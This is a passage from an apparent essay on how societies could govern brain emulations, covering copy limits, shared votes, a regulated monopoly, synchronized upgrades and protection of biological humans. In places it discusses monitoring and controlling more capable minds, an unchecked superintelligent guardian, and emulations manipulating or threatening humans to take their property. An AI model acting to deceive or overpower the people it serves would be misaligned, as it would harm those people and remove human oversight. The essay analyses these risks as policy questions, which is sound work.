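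Inspectors could enforce a ban fairly easily at first, because a single emulation fills 20,000 H100s and uses 14 megawatts. They could find the building, but they could not tell from its electricity use whether the chips were running an illegal copy or an ordinary AI model. They would have to examine the software, which could mean examining a person's mind. The joint teams of copied inspectors that Shulman proposed for treaties could do this without being any more capable than the people they inspected. Enforcement would get harder as emulations became smaller. One that fitted on 270 chips would use about 190 kilowatts, and its owner could hide it in an office building.

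Strict limits would also defeat the purpose of emulation unless AI had to obey them too.

### One vote for each original person

*Ideas wanted*, a post from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, asks what becomes of "one person, one vote" when one person can be copied repeatedly. A commenter replies that giving every copy a vote would force governments either to restrict copying severely or to leave most copies without legal status. Otherwise a rich candidate could win an election by copying herself. Limiting the copies' votes would leave people free to make copies.

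Dearnaley proposes one vote for each original biological person, shared among all her copies and, if she survives the scan, herself. An electoral office could enforce this by registering each person when she is scanned and accepting only one ballot from the group. The office could do this without being smarter than the voters, as long as whoever ran the copies gave it honest records.

Giving all copies of one person a single shared vote would produce odd results if emulated people became numerous. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects the emulated population to descend from perhaps a few hundred to a thousand people. Ten billion copies of a thousand originals would have only a thousand votes, and 8 billion biological people could outvote them 8 million to one. Copies of the same person would also have to cast a single ballot, even though they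 might agree on nothing after living apart for fifty years.

Emulated people would probably not accept being second-class citizens for long, and Dearnaley himself says they will resent it. He told a reader that an advanced society has to be egalitarian, because even a few disaffected people with technical skill could do enormous damage. He also wants all copies of a person to share one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. This is harder to defend than a shared vote, since torturing one of ten copies would hurt that copy as much as if the other nine did not exist.

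Voting rules also restrain only people who accept the result. A ruler who could staff an army with loyal copies could stay in power without the copies' votes.

### A regulated monopoly

Governments could instead let only one public body scan brains and run emulations. It could choose carefully whom to scan first, refuse to make risky changes to their minds and stop anyone from building up a private army of copies. Early on, rivals would be easy to stop, because scanning a brain within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes.

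But this arrangement would create a superior power, even if everyone in it were human. The monopoly would host every emulated person and have all of a host's powers over them, and its managers would be the sort of people Dearnaley warns about in the first premise. Its emulated staff might also become more capable than the officials supervising them. Outside courts, elected directors and rival inspectors could help, provided they kept the ability to shut the monopoly down. Splitting the work between several countries would make abuse harder, but it would also give each a reason to race ahead of the others.

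### Raising everyone together

The other option is to let people become more capable, but only together. Chalmers advises people to "go slow" with AI by designing early systems without the goal of creating more advanced ones, which would give people time to study each generation before allowing the next. Emulated people could similarly agree that nobody would get a second upgrade until everyone had received the first.

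Equals could enforce this, because at every stage the group would still be stronger than any one member. Enforcement would depend on frequent inspections. If someone could secretly double her ability every month, she might be 4,096 times as capable as the rest by the time of a yearly inspection, but only twice as capable by the time of a monthly one. Inspectors would have to visit about every month and a half to keep the difference below threefold. They would also have to measure ability in someone with a strong reason to hide it.

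Including everybody would be very expensive. Eon's web page projects that an upload will cost $7 million in the second year of its plan and $100,000 in the sixth. Even at the lower price, which looks extremely optimistic, scanning 8 billion people would cost $800 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output, not counting the computers to run them. For a long time, only people who had already been emulated would be included.

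### If someone has already pulled ahead

Equals can prevent a large gap in capability more easily than they can close one. If one person had already become far more capable than everyone else combined, Dearnaley's guardian might be the only protection left. But people would need to know how to align a superintelligence before they could build the guardian, and the emulated people it protected could not check its reasoning. The guardian would also be their master in Pettit's sense.

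Emulated people might reduce a stronger AI's power by letting it detect crimes but not punish them. A human court would hear its evidence and decide what to do. This would work for crimes the court could understand, such as running an illegal copy. In a case about subtle manipulation, the judges might have little choice but to convict whomever the AI accused.

One of Dearnaley's readers suggests that if people can't align an AI, they could edit, monitor and control an emulated human instead. The reader calls this dystopian, because it means enslaving and experimenting on a human mind, but would accept it to save humanity. Dearnaley thinks that making an emulated human selfless enough would be technically harder than aligning an AI, and that persuading every emulated person to be altered this way would be extremely difficult politically.

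### People who stay biological

Even a fair arrangement among emulated people might leave biological humans behind. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, discusses the future described in Hanson's *The Age of Em* in *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* (Scientific American). He thinks biological humans would be unlikely to keep up with fast emulated people and their copies.

Hanson writes that humans would "live comfortably on the margins of the em society", but this applies only to some of them. *The Social Science of Computerized Brains* (Baum, 2017), a review of Hanson's book, quotes his view that people who owned part of the new economy "could retain substantial wealth", while everyone else would be "likely to starve". Baum thinks even the owners would be in danger, because much smarter emulated people with a profit motive could trick or threaten them into giving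 up their property.

Hanson's comparison with retirement is a partial answer. If emulated people used the same property law among themselves, they could not easily rob biological humans without making their own property less secure. But *Might law save us from uncaring AI?* warns that this protection weakens when an obvious line divides two groups, because the stronger group can then rob the weaker one without its own members expecting to be next. Such a line would divide biological and emulated people, and special limits on emulated people's speed or copies would make it sharper. Rules meant to protect biological humans could make them easier to single out. A common law with one vote for each original person would avoid some of this danger.

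A common law could still favour people who think faster. If both sides in a lawsuit have 30 days to appeal, an emulated lawyer at a speedup of 5 has 150 subjective days to prepare, and one at a speedup of 1,000 has 82 years. Honest courts also would not stop prices from rising. A pensioner who could no longer afford electricity because data centres paid more for it would have nobody to sue. Hanson admits in *Seek Peace, Not Values* that people can reasonably fear being outbid by the rich even when everyone keeps the peace.

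Biological people would have some leverage at first. Baum notes that if emulated people were crowded into a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them all in a war. But this vulnerability would also give emulated people a strong reason to disarm everyone else.

Emulated people might protect biological humans out of affection or duty. Scientific American's *Would You Live Forever (If You Could)?* describes an argument by the philosopher Ronald Sandler that enhanced people would still owe moral concern to ordinary ones. The article presents this argument as hard to dispute, but the outcome as even harder to imagine. The first emulated people would at least have parents, children and friends who were still biological. But if emulated people ran five times faster than biological ones, someone who uploaded when her daughter was born would have lived another hundred years by the daughter's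 twentieth birthday.

Offering everyone the chance to upload would help only those willing to take it. Baum thinks the biggest risk is that emulations might not be conscious, in which case unfeeling copies could replace humanity. Someone who shared that fear would have to undergo a procedure she believed might kill her to avoid being inferior.
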